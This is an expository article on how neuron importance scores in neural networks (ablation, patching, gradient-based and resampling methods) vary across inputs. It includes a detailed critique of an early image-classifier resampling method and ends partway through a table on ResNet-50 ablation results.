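# Stability of neuron importance scores across inputs

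## What a neuron importance score measures, and how it can change with the input

A neuron importance score estimates how much one neuron of an artificial neural network contributes to a chosen output. Researchers use these scores to locate the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour, to decide which neurons to remove or edit, and to explain single predictions. They usually run the network on one input and then either disturb the neuron or compute how sensitive the output is to it. The neuron may not score as high on another input, such as a noisier copy of the same photograph, a rewording of the same question, or a second example of the same task. If the scores change a lot between such inputs, an explanation or edit based on them may hold only for the input used to compute them.

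### Neurons, MLP blocks and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output in layers of units. Each unit combines numbers from earlier layers using learned weights, then applies a simple non-linear function to produce its activation. This function is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations depend on the input.

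The definition of a neuron depends on the type of network. In an image network, a neuron is usually a channel, also called a filter or feature map, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position of the image. A channel therefore has a grid of activations, and researchers typically sum the scores over the grid to get one score per channel.

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately. Both add their outputs to the stream, so the stream after any layer is a running sum of everything computed so far, and the output of one block can affect any later block. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much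 Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the stream as a shared communication channel.

An MLP block expands the stream into a longer list of hidden units, applies a non-linear function to each one separately, and then compresses the list with a matrix called the down projection. A language model's neurons are these hidden units, taken just before the down projection. Some earlier work instead scored the entries of the block's output, which is added to the stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue against this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, because the non-linear function acts on each hidden unit separately and so gives individual units a special standing that individual output entries lack. In the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, they needed about a hundred times fewer hidden units than output entries to account for how the model matches verbs to subjects. The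 models of two to four billion parameters that Li and Subramani examined have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons each.

### Activation size, ablation and patching

F(x) is the quantity to explain on input x, and a(x) is the activation of one neuron on that input. For an image classifier, F is commonly the raw score (logit) of the predicted class. For a language model, it may be the log-probability of the correct next token or the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens.

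The simplest importance score is the activation a(x) itself, but it is a poor one. A ReLU activation is never negative, so it cannot show whether the neuron raises or lowers the output, and a neuron can be very active without affecting the output at all. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) illustrated the second problem with an experiment in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. They kept only the top-scoring units in one layer of an image classifier and measured how well the reduced network still recognised a given class. When they chose units by average activation, they had to keep at least half the layer to match the original network. With a gradient-based score, keeping as little as 1% could be enough.

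Ablation is the direct approach. One fixes the neuron's activation at zero, leaves everything else to run as usual, and takes the difference:

ablation effect = F(x) − F(x, with a set to 0)

A positive value means that the neuron supports the output. However, zero is an arbitrary choice and an unusual value for some neurons. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) cite earlier warnings that zero ablation can push a model outside its normal range of activations and break it even when the ablated part is unimportant. Many researchers therefore use mean ablation, which fixes the activation at its average over a set of inputs. The two methods often agree fairly well. When Li and Subramani ablated sets of neurons both ways, the losses of accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 for sets chosen by one scoring method and 0.80 for sets chosen by another.

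Activation patching replaces the activation with the value it takes on a contrasting input x′. Hanna and colleagues give the example of "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for a verb like "are", and its corrupted partner "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The score is

patching effect = F(x) − F(x, with a set to a(x′))

The two sentences differ almost only in the number of the noun, so patching singles out neurons that carry that difference. A neuron that the model needs to produce any English verb will have a large ablation effect but may have no patching effect. (Many papers subtract in the opposite order, which flips the sign.) A patching score depends on two inputs, so it can change when the contrasting input changes, even if the original input stays the same.

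Both methods give the exact effect of their intervention, but they are slow because each neuron needs its own run of the network on each example. With 300,000 neurons and a thousand examples, that is 300 million runs.

### Estimating the effects from gradients

The gradient ∂F/∂a is the rate at which the output changes when the neuron's activation changes by a very small amount. One backward pass through the network, the computation that training already relies on, gives this rate for all neurons at once. Multiplying it by the activation gives

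gradient × activation = a(x) · ∂F/∂a

which estimates the ablation effect on the assumption that the output would go on changing at the same rate all the way down to a = 0. To estimate a patching effect, one replaces a(x) with the difference a(x) − a(x′). The estimate is exact if the output depends on the neuron linearly, and can be arbitrarily bad if it does not.

Integrated gradients corrects for this by averaging the gradient along a path instead of taking it at the end point only. For a single neuron that moves from 0 to its actual value while the rest of its layer stays put, the score is

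a(x) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂a (with a set to α·a(x)) dα

This integral exactly equals the neuron's ablation effect when only that neuron moves along the path, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Moving many neurons together saves compute because one set of backward passes gives the integrals for all of them, but each integral then no longer equals that neuron's own ablation effect. The integrals instead add up to the effect of ablating all the neurons together.

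Conductance is the version in which the whole input moves, for example from a black image to the photograph. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined it as the part of the input's integrated gradients that flows through a given neuron. The original formula sums over all input variables and was slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that it reduces to

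conductance = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂a · da/dα dα

where α runs from the baseline input to the real one. In words: at each small step along the path, multiply the change in the neuron's activation by the gradient at that point, and add up the products. Conductance has a property called completeness, meaning that the scores of all neurons in a layer add up to the total change in output between the baseline and the real input.

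Dhamdhere and colleagues also compared the scores with the effects of ablation in an Inception image classifier, using 100 photographs and the ten channels with the highest conductance for each. The correlation with the ablation effect was 0.92 for gradient × activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for plain activation. They warn against concluding that gradient × activation is the better score, because ablating one channel at a time is close to taking a gradient in one large step, which favours that score.

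Three gradient-based methods for language models matter here. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores connections between components. It multiplies the difference in the sending component's output between the two inputs by the gradient of F at the receiving component's input. Scoring a neuron works the same way, with the gradient taken at the neuron itself. Scoring the whole model takes two forward passes and one backward pass. EAP's estimates matched real patching only weakly. On a small model completing Python documentation strings, Syed and colleagues found an R² of 0.27, meaning that the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the true effects. EAP was nonetheless good at recovering the connections that earlier researchers had identified by hand.

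A particular weakness of EAP is that a zero gradient gives a zero score, even where a larger change in the activation would matter a great deal. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over a few points on the straight line between the token embeddings (the model's numerical representations of the tokens) of the corrupted and the original text:

(a(x) − a(x′)) · average of ∂F/∂a over m points on the line

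They found m = 5 to be enough.

Relevance patching (RelP) still uses a single backward pass, but replaces the ordinary gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes the output back through the layers while trying to keep the total constant. RelP treats the attention weights and normalisation factors as constants, treats each non-linear function as multiplication by a fixed number, and halves the signal where two quantities multiply. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, tested it on 100 pairs of sentences in which the model must name the person who receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, ordinary attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with true patching, while RelP reached 0.956. In that case, a ranking of MLP blocks by the ordinary gradient would have had almost no relation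 to their causal effects, and we could learn little about the model from any instability in the ranking.

### One input, a class or a whole dataset

A statement such as "this neuron is important for recognising cars" leaves out the inputs over which it is supposed to hold. Leino and colleagues make this explicit. Their score has two settings: a quantity of interest, which is F above, and a distribution of interest P, which is the set of inputs under study together with their weights. The influence of a neuron is the average gradient over that distribution:

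influence = E[∂F/∂a], with x drawn from P

If P is a single image, the score is the gradient at that image and helps explain one prediction. If P covers all images of cats, the score concerns the class. P can also cover the entire dataset, or the points on the line between an image and a baseline, which gives something close to integrated gradients. Any other score can be averaged in the same way, but positive and negative effects can cancel. A neuron that adds 1 to the output on half the inputs and subtracts 1 on the rest gets an average of zero, the same as a neuron that never affects the output.

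Researchers disagree about whether a gradient alone measures importance. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs a neuron's activation, −1, unchanged. The gradient is +1, although the neuron has lowered the output by 1 from a baseline of zero. Leino and colleagues reply that influence (how sensitive the output is to the neuron) and attribution (how much of the output is due to the neuron) are different quantities, and that completeness is a reasonable requirement only for attribution, if at all. On this view, an influence of +1 and an attribution of −1 are both correct in the example. Attribution seems more relevant for choosing neurons to ablate or edit.

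Leino and colleagues tested how much is lost by using a class average instead of importance scores computed for a single image. They used VGG16, an image classifier, and five randomly chosen classes. They switched off units of a late layer in order of importance and measured how the score of the predicted class fell. The order came either from the image itself or from the average over its class, and the two resulting curves differed very little. When they did the same with pixels, the order from the single image worked much better. This makes sense, since a wheel can appear anywhere in a photograph and still activate the same unit. The result is encouraging for stability, but it concerns one layer near the output of one network, and two rather different orderings can make the class score fall equally fast.

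Importance scores averaged over a class can also help classify new images. Dhamdhere and colleagues selected the five channels with the highest average importance for each of several sets of classes, and trained a simple classifier on those channels. The classifier was right on 69% of new images with conductance, 57% with gradient × activation, and 47% with activation. Gradient × activation had tracked the effects of single ablations best, but it was worse than conductance at finding channels that characterise a class.

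A more basic reason to look at many inputs is that a single input cannot show which directions in a layer the network reuses. If we treat all the activations of a layer as a vector, the direction that mattered for the output on a single input is trivially the direction of that vector. Repeating this for each input makes every activation vector a separate feature, which explains nothing about how the network generalises. To generalise, a network has to reuse a small set of directions across many inputs. The argument is somewhat weaker for neurons than for directions in general, because the neurons are given in advance and we can at least rank them on a single input. But that ranking does not show which of the top neurons will rank highly again on the next input.

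Some computations are specific to a few inputs, and a search for computations that recur will miss them. How serious this is depends on the purpose of the search. Averaging a neuron's importance score across inputs hides its effect on particular ones. If the goal is only to find neurons whose effect is ever strong, a low enough threshold on the average will keep those that matter a lot on a handful of inputs, but it will also keep many others.

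Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a component's effect as a random variable that depends on the input and, for patching, on the contrasting input too. Researchers usually want the mean effect over all inputs of a certain kind, but they have to estimate it from a sample, sometimes a sample of one.

### Three ways for a score to change

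A network of two neurons is enough to show how scores become unstable. Let a and b be their activations, neither of them negative, and let the output be

f = min(1, a + b)

The output grows with the sum of the two neurons' values until it reaches 1, then stays there. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a small network of this shape to show how saturation affects importance scores. The table below gives the scores of neuron a at four points. In the last column, both neurons move together from zero to their actual values.

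| (a, b) | Output f | Ablation effect of a | Gradient × activation of a | Integrated gradients of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | undefined (exactly at the bend) | 1 |
| (0.51, 0.5) | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0.48, 0.5) | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

In the first two rows, neuron a has the same activation and the output before ablation is the same, but ablating a has different effects. At (1, 1), neuron b is enough to keep the output at 1, so ablating a changes nothing. At (1, 0), ablating a lowers the output from 1 to 0. Both effects are exact, so the importance of a really does depend on the input, and a better method would not and should not remove this variation. Integrated gradients scores for a also change, but the contrast is smaller (0.5 against 1) because the method divides the credit between the two neurons at (1, 1).

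In the last two rows, by contrast, gradient × activation changes because of estimation error, while the neuron's contribution stays nearly the same. Between (0.51, 0.5) and (0.48, 0.5), the ablation effect only falls from 0.50 to 0.48, but gradient × activation jumps from 0 to 0.48. At the first point the sum is 1.01, just past the bend, where the curve is flat and the gradient is zero. At the second the sum is 0.98 and the gradient is 1.

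The score can also be too large. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU whose output stays at zero until its input exceeds 10. As the input passes 10, the gradient times the input jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10, although the output is still close to zero.

Redundancy can also make scores unstable, even without a real change in importance or a bad estimate. At (0.62, 0.60), the ablation effect is 0.40 for a and 0.38 for b. At (0.60, 0.62), the two effects are swapped. The output is 1 at both points, and each effect changes by only 0.02. But anyone who keeps only the top neuron will pick a on the first input and b on the second, so the two selections will not overlap. With thousands of partly redundant neurons, those near the cut-off between selected and rejected can swap places in the same way.

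Redundancy can also hide a neuron's importance when neurons are ablated one at a time. At (1, 1), ablating either a or b alone has no effect, but ablating both changes the output from 1 to 0. The amount of redundancy varies between networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues could change the Inception classifier's prediction by removing an average of 3.7 of its 5,484 channels. In a network that classified reviews as positive or negative, they found a relatively large number of influential channels for every input and concluded that the network's behaviour was redundant.

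In practice the three sources occur together, and a drop in agreement between two inputs does not show which one caused it. Three checks can help if there is enough compute. Exact ablation on both inputs measures the real change in importance. Comparing the estimate with exact ablation on the same input measures the estimate's error. Ablating each input's selected set of neurons on the other input helps show whether two different sets are interchangeable. If each set does about the same damage on both inputs, the change in membership may not matter much.

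### An early warning from image explanations

Concern about unstable explanations began with the importance of input features, before the work on language model neurons. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, computed importance maps, which score each pixel, for 512 photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly. They shifted every pixel value up or down at random by the same small amount. People can barely see the difference, and the classifier gave the same labels. At a shift of 8, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues), which compares activations with those on a reference input. Shifts designed to disturb the map changed it much more than random ones did, and in one example they moved the focus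 from a truck to a cloud above it.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the problem to curvature. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so changing the input cannot alter the explanation, but in a curved model the gradient changes by roughly the second derivative of the output times the change in input. With tens of thousands of pixels, many tiny changes can add up. Ghorbani and colleagues also note that the map is correct at both inputs, because it shows the network's sensitivity at each one, and the sensitivity itself changes. This is not an error for someone who wants to know the effect of an infinitesimal change, but someone who reads the map as a list of the parts of the picture that led to the label is misled for at least one of the inputs.

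These results are about pixels and may not hold for neurons. The VGG16 experiment gives some reason to expect neuron scores to be steadier. But the gradient at a neuron comes from the same curved function, so it can change abruptly for the same reasons.

### Measuring stability

Three statistics recur in this literature, and they apply to different objects: one neuron's score, a ranking of all neurons, and a selected set.

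The coefficient of variation of a neuron's score is the standard deviation of the score over many inputs, divided by the absolute value of its mean. If (1, 1) and (1, 0) were equally common inputs in the example above, the ablation effect of a would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the coefficient would be 1. Méloux and colleagues found values near 0.5 for the exact effects of connections in the language model GPT-2 small. The coefficient is hard to interpret when the mean is close to zero, as it is for most neurons in a large model, because small fluctuations then produce very large values.

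Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of the same neurons. If d is the difference between a neuron's two ranks and there are n neurons without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's correlation is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It can compare two inputs, or two methods on one input. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG and RelP scores for attention heads and MLP blocks on the same example and found an average correlation of only 0.36. Because the input was the same, the disagreement comes entirely from the methods. A drawback of Spearman's correlation is that it counts every neuron equally. In a model with 300,000 neurons, the order of the many that do almost nothing can outweigh the order of the few hundred that matter.

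The Jaccard index looks only at the selected neurons. For two sets A and B it is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have no member in common. It is stricter than the plain share of common members. Two sets of equal size that share half their members have an index of 1/3, and a 30% overlap like that in the pixel experiment corresponds to about 0.18. It also depends on the cut-off, and, as redundancy shows, it can fall to zero when the scores have scarcely moved.

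An index also needs a baseline, because two selections made at random will overlap somewhat. Suppose that each contains a fraction f of N neurons. A given neuron is in both with probability f², so the expected intersection is f²N. The union is then 2fN − f²N, and the index is about

f²N / (2fN − f²N) = f / (2 − f)

The index expected by chance is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05, for f = 10%. It is 0.005 for f = 1% and 0.18 for f = 30%. An index of 0.18 is therefore far above chance when 1% of the neurons are selected, but at chance level when 30% are.

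The formula assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be selected, but real selections tend to favour certain layers. If two methods each pick 10% of a network's neurons, all from the same half of the layers, they are choosing 20% of that half, and the value expected by chance rises to 0.11. A fairer baseline would use random neurons from the same layers, in the same numbers, as the selections being tested.

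## Ranking an image classifier's neurons over fifty noisy copies of one image

Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*, made an early case for choosing neurons that matter on many nearby inputs instead of one. They wanted to understand and correct the decisions of image classifiers, for example in a robot that has to notice people. They proposed making fifty noisy copies of a photograph and ranking neurons by how they behave across all the copies. They presented the work as a talk at a workshop of ICML 2017, a machine learning conference, and the experiments are correspondingly small.

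### The four scores it set out to improve

The proposal responded to APPLE (Automatic Patch Pattern Labeling for Explanation), an earlier method from the same university. Konam, Quah and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Understanding Convolutional Networks with APPLE*. APPLE ranks the neurons of an image classifier, finds the patch of the picture that each top neuron responds to, and uses a second classifier to label the patch (an eye, a paw). It offers four importance scores for a neuron, which here means a channel. Two are the sum and the variance of the activations in the channel's grid. The other two are the sum and the variance of the weights that the next layer applies to the channel's output.

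Lengerich and colleagues object that these scores use a single datapoint and can therefore be sensitive to noise. They did not measure the sensitivity, but the worry is reasonable for the two activation scores. It makes no sense for the two weight scores. Weights stay fixed after training, so the weight sum and weight variance are the same for a photograph, a noisy copy of it and a photograph of something else. Their rankings have a Jaccard index of 1 between any two inputs, and they carry no information about any of them. (Konam and colleagues do restrict the weight scores to neurons that are active on the image. As printed, though, the condition admits any activation of zero or more, and since a ReLU never outputs less than zero, it excludes nothing.)

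Stability cannot be the only aim, because the important neurons differ from class to class and a single list, however stable, cannot be right for all of them. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) took VGG-16, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, and measured how much each of the 512 channels in its last convolutional layer mattered for each kind. Switching off the twenty most important channels for "ski resort" cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The other classes behaved similarly.

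### Fifty copies and two new scores

Lengerich and colleagues borrowed the idea of sampling around an input from LIME, a 2016 method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour near that input. They multiply every pixel of the image by its own random number, 1 + N(0, 0.1), where N is a normal distribution, and repeat this to get 50 copies. They do not specify whether 0.1 is the standard deviation or the variance. A typical pixel changes by about 10% if it is the standard deviation and about 32% if it is the variance. If the software stores black as zero, multiplying leaves black pixels unchanged and changes bright pixels the most. Neurons that respond to dark parts of a photograph will then look steadier than others, whatever their role in the classifier.

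The first new score is activation-output correlation. If zᵢ is the neuron's activation on copy i, oᵢ is the network's output on that copy, and z̄ and ō are their averages, the score is

|Σ(zᵢ − z̄)(oᵢ − ō)| / √( Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² · Σ(oᵢ − ō)² )

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient without its sign. A neuron scores 1 if its activation and the output have an exact linear relation, and 0 if they have none. Lengerich and colleagues use it to approximate the neuron's influence on the output.

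The second is activation precision, the inverse of the variance of the neuron's activation across the copies. The reasoning is that all fifty copies show the same thing, so a perfect model would give the same output for each. Variation in a neuron's activation then suggests that it responds to accidental details, and a steady neuron has presumably picked up a feature that generalises. A neuron that never fires is also perfectly steady, so they first discard neurons whose activation is below a threshold λ. They do not give the value of λ.

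These two scores are hard to combine because precision is highest for a neuron that hardly varies, while correlation is defined only when both the neuron and the output vary. The output of the perfect model in the argument never changes, so the correlation is zero divided by zero.

### The printed precision formula is not a variance

The formula for precision in the paper averages the following quantity over all positions of the neuron's grid:

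1 / ( Σzᵢ² − (Σzᵢ)² )

The denominator lacks the factors of 1/n that would make it a variance. The correct version is

1 / ( (1/n)·Σzᵢ² − ((1/n)·Σzᵢ)² )

The difference affects the ranking of neurons as well as the scale of their scores. If the activation has mean m and standard deviation s over the fifty copies, the printed denominator equals 50·(s² − 49m²), which is negative unless s is more than seven times m. For a mean of 1, the printed score is −0.000408 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and −0.000410 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it barely depends on how steady the neuron is. The score rises to −0.000102 with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The correct formula gives 100, 4 and 100 for the same three cases. Anyone who implemented the formula as printed would mostly be ranking neurons by the size of their average activation.

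This is probably a mistake in the write-up. The paper's formulas for APPLE's two variances omit the same factors, even though Konam and colleagues use the usual symbol for variance, and the correlation formula includes all its factors. But the text alone doesn't show which version produced the results.

Even the correct version has a weakness, because it inverts the variance at each grid position before averaging. Suppose a channel has 196 positions, of which 195 have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 0.0001. The average precision is then 52 instead of 1, so a single position determines the channel's rank. The threshold does not help if it applies to the neuron as a whole. Taking the inverse of the average variance would avoid the problem.

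### The tests on a person detector

Lengerich and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on the INRIA person dataset to tell images with people from images without. For each image, they took the five top-ranked neurons in each of layers 3 to 9, 35 in total. To find the patch of the image corresponding to a neuron, they set all other activations in its layer to zero and used a deconvolutional network to run the network's operations in reverse, down to the pixels. They left out earlier layers because the patches were too small to be useful, and later layers because the patches covered most of the image.

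They then measured accuracy by training a second, much smaller network on the selected patches and testing how well it classified held-out ones. They measured localization by looking at each patch and calculating the share that contained any part of a person, averaged over five test images.

| Score | Computed from | Localization, top 5 | Accuracy, top 5 | Localization, top 20 | Accuracy, top 20 |
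|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight sum | Weights only | 0.94 | 0.607 | 0.82 | 0.703 |
| Weight variance | Weights only | 0.91 | 0.787 | 0.80 | 0.948 |
| Activation sum | One image | 0.92 | 0.734 | 0.79 | 0.862 |
| Activation variance | One image | 0.91 | 0.711 | 0.80 | 0.857 |
| Activation-output correlation | Fifty copies | 0.93 | 0.705 | 0.85 | 0.931 |
| Activation precision | Fifty copies | 0.96 | 0.940 | 0.91 | 0.901 |

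With the top five patches, precision has the highest accuracy, at 0.94 against 0.787 for the next best score. With the top twenty, its accuracy drops to 0.901, and both weight variance and correlation overtake it. No other score becomes less accurate when more patches are included. Weight variance reaches 0.948, the highest accuracy in the table, although it does not depend on the image. Using fifty copies was not enough to produce a gain, since correlation does worse with the top five patches than three of the four scores it was supposed to improve on.

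The localization results are weaker evidence. Each score is based on 175 patches, 35 from each of five photographs, so the lead of 0.96 over 0.94 is a difference of three or four patches. The lead for the top twenty is larger (0.91 against 0.85), but it still rests on only five photographs, and patches from the same photograph tend to succeed or fail together.

There is also no comparison with randomly chosen neurons. Konam and colleagues included one when they tested the four APPLE scores on 360 images of polar bears, dogs and people. Random neurons had a localization of 0.54, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for neurons ranked by the four scores, so the ranked neurons find the object far more often than chance. But the second classifier correctly named the body part in 61.4% of the patches from random neurons and in 61.0% to 69.7% of those from ranked neurons. A second classifier's accuracy on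 the patches therefore seems to be a poor test of whether the neurons were well chosen.

More seriously, neither test measures how changing a neuron affects the output. A patch with a person in it shows where a neuron responds, but the classifier may not use that neuron.

### Whether the rankings became more stable

Lengerich and colleagues never measured the stability of their scores across inputs, although it was the reason for the method. They report a Jaccard index, but it compares the neurons selected by precision with those selected by correlation on the same images, whereas a test of stability would compare one score on two inputs. The index rose during training along with the classifier's accuracy, and they conclude that in a good network the influential neurons are also the ones with generalisable features.

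The missing experiment is to rank the neurons on each of two separate batches of fifty copies and compute the overlap between the rankings, then do the same with two single copies and one of the APPLE activation scores. If the overlap between the batches is clearly higher, resampling has helped.

Fifty noisy copies may not be enough to rank the neurons consistently. Averaging an activation over fifty copies reduces the noise by a factor of about seven, but a variance is harder to estimate than a mean. With fifty copies and normally distributed activations, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 20% of the true variance (the square root of 2/49), so neurons whose precisions differ by less than that could easily swap places from one batch to the next. The correlation is similarly hard to estimate from fifty copies.

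### Correlations that arise by chance

Suppose that none of the neurons in a layer has anything to do with the output. Over n = 50 copies, the correlation of each with the output will still not be exactly zero. It will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about

1/√(n − 1) = 1/7 ≈ 0.14

Layers 8 and 9 of VGG-16, which were among those tested, have 512 channels each. The largest of 512 chance correlations should lie near the value c that one channel in 512 exceeds, in either direction:

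512 · P(|r| > c) = 1, so P(|r| > c) ≈ 0.002

For a normal distribution, this probability corresponds to 3.1 standard deviations, so c ≈ 3.1 × 0.14, or a little over 0.4 (the exact distribution gives 0.43). The same calculation with 5 in place of 1 gives about 0.36 for the fifth-largest correlation. So in a layer of 512 irrelevant channels, the top five would have correlations of roughly 0.36 to 0.43, which many readers would take for a real effect. Lengerich and colleagues do not report how high the correlations of their selected neurons were.

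The channels of a real network are not independent, which somewhat lowers the largest correlation expected by chance, and many of them do affect the output. So the selected neurons may not have been selected by chance, but fifty copies are too few to rule that possibility out. Using more copies would have taken little compute, since each needs only one forward run of the network. With 1,000 copies, the largest chance correlation falls to about 0.1.

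Even with more copies, a neuron's activation can correlate with the output without affecting it. If the noise brightens a face, a neuron that detects faces will respond more strongly, and the output for "person" may rise as well, even if the later layers ignore that neuron and rely on others like it. A neuron with a tiny effect can also have a correlation of 1. Establishing influence requires ablating the neuron or at least computing the gradient of the output with respect to its activation.

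### Steady activation is not steady importance

Precision measures how consistent a neuron's activation is, although the stated aim was to find neurons that are consistently important. In the two-neuron network f = min(1, a + b), neuron a has an activation of 1 at both (1, 1) and (1, 0), so it would be rated perfectly steady even though its ablation effect goes from 0 to 1.

The ranking can also favour neurons that respond to everything. For example, one neuron might have an activation of 5 on every photograph, with a standard deviation of 0.1 among noisy copies. Its precision is 1/0.1² = 100. A second neuron might have an activation of 5 when the picture contains a person and 0 when it does not, with a standard deviation of 0.2 among noisy copies of a picture with a person. Its precision is 1/0.2² = 25. The first neuron ranks higher, although it cannot help to tell people from anything else,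 and the threshold λ does not remove it because its activation is high.

Precision also depends on the arbitrary scale of a neuron's activation. Halving a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while doubling its outgoing weights leaves the network's function exactly the same, but it cuts the variance of the neuron's activation to a quarter and so quadruples its precision.

Research on pruning, which removes neurons to make networks smaller and faster, gives evidence that low variance does not make a neuron important. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache, 2025) removes neurons from the hidden layers of MLP blocks in image transformers, choosing those whose activation varies least across different images. It uses each removed neuron's average activation to adjust the next layer's bias, so the network keeps the constant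 part of that neuron's contribution. Replacing an activation with its mean gives an expected squared error equal to its variance, so replacing the lowest-variance neurons introduces the least error.

In DeiT-Base, Berisha and colleagues removed the 20% of hidden neurons with the lowest variance and added their averages back. Accuracy fell only from 81.73% to 80.87%, without retraining. Removing the lowest-variance half this way reduced accuracy to 66.40%, and removing the same half without adding the averages back reduced it to 26.04%. The low-variance neurons do contribute, but much of their contribution is constant. Setting such a neuron to zero can therefore make it look important, even though mean ablation will have little effect.

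It also matters where one measures the variance. Choosing units by the variance of their signal before the non-linear function (z in Lengerich and colleagues' notation) instead of after it left an accuracy of only 0.43%, because the function mostly removes large swings among negative values, so they don't reach the next layer.

Berisha and colleagues measured variance across different images, while Lengerich and colleagues measured it across copies of one image, so none of this refutes precision outright. A good person detector's activation should vary little among copies and a lot between photographs with and without people. That suggests dividing the variance across photographs by the variance across copies. If half of all photographs show a person, the person detector in the example gets 6.25/0.04, or about 156, and the neuron that responds to everything gets zero. Another option is to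 penalize variation in the neuron's effect instead of its activation, for example by ranking neurons by a lower bound on their mean effect.

### Weight size as a measure of importance

Weight variance did well in the person-detection test, which raises the question of how informative the size of weights is. Weights are usually spread around zero, so their variance is close to their average square, which measures size. In the weight sum, however, positive and negative weights cancel. For example, an edge detector's outgoing weights of +1 and −1 add up to zero. This may be why the weight sum had the lowest accuracy in the table.

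For whole channels, there is some evidence that weight size indicates importance. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, switched off the channels of AlexNet, an older image classifier, one at a time. Overall accuracy always fell by less than one percentage point, but accuracy for single classes fell by up to 50 points. The waterfall class lost that much when they switched off a channel that responds to waterfalls. The sum of the absolute values of a channel's own weights correlated with both the drop in overall accuracy and the drop for the worst-affected class. But in the transformers of Berisha and colleagues, weight size was a very poor guide. Removing the half of DeiT-Base's hidden units with the smallest weights left accuracy at 0.37%, compared with 66.40% for removal by variance.

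In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) use "neuron" to mean a single weight, one connection between units, so their results concern a finer level than channels. They ranked all weights of a trained network by absolute value, and again by how much accuracy changed when they set each one to zero. At most about a quarter of the weights in the top tenth by absolute value were also in the top tenth by effect, compared with a tenth expected by chance. The corresponding Jaccard indices are about 0.14 and 0.05.

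As a group, however, the large weights matter a great deal. When Chen and colleagues added the same small constant to each of the top tenth of ResNet-18's weights, its accuracy on the image dataset CIFAR-10 fell by 45 percentage points. The same change to a random tenth lowered accuracy by 6 points, and to the bottom tenth by 1 point. They also deleted each tenth in turn and retrained the remaining weights. The network recovered from every deletion except that of the top tenth. In the larger networks, the lasting damage came from losing a narrow band around the top 0.1% of weights.

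The low overlap and the large group effect are compatible. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that removing a single weight from a network with millions changes accuracy by about as much as random noise does. This makes the ranking partly random, which pulls any overlap towards the chance level, so the true agreement may be higher than a quarter. The researchers give no error estimates. Deleting the largest weights also removes much of the network's capacity, which could explain part of the failure to recover. The fairest reading is that weight size gives some indication of which parts a network relies on in general, but cannot identify the parts it used for one particular photograph.

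### How a neuron's effect spreads over many images

In Lengerich and colleagues' method, all fifty copies stay close to one photograph, and the threshold λ keeps only neurons that are fairly active on it. This would be enough if a neuron affected the classifier mainly on images that activate it strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested that assumption in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They set each channel of the classifier ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded the change in accuracy and in loss (the error that training minimises) for every image in the ImageNet validation set. Then they sorted the images by how strongly they activate the channel and computed what share of the channel's total effect came from the images that activate it most.

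| Images that activate the channel most | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

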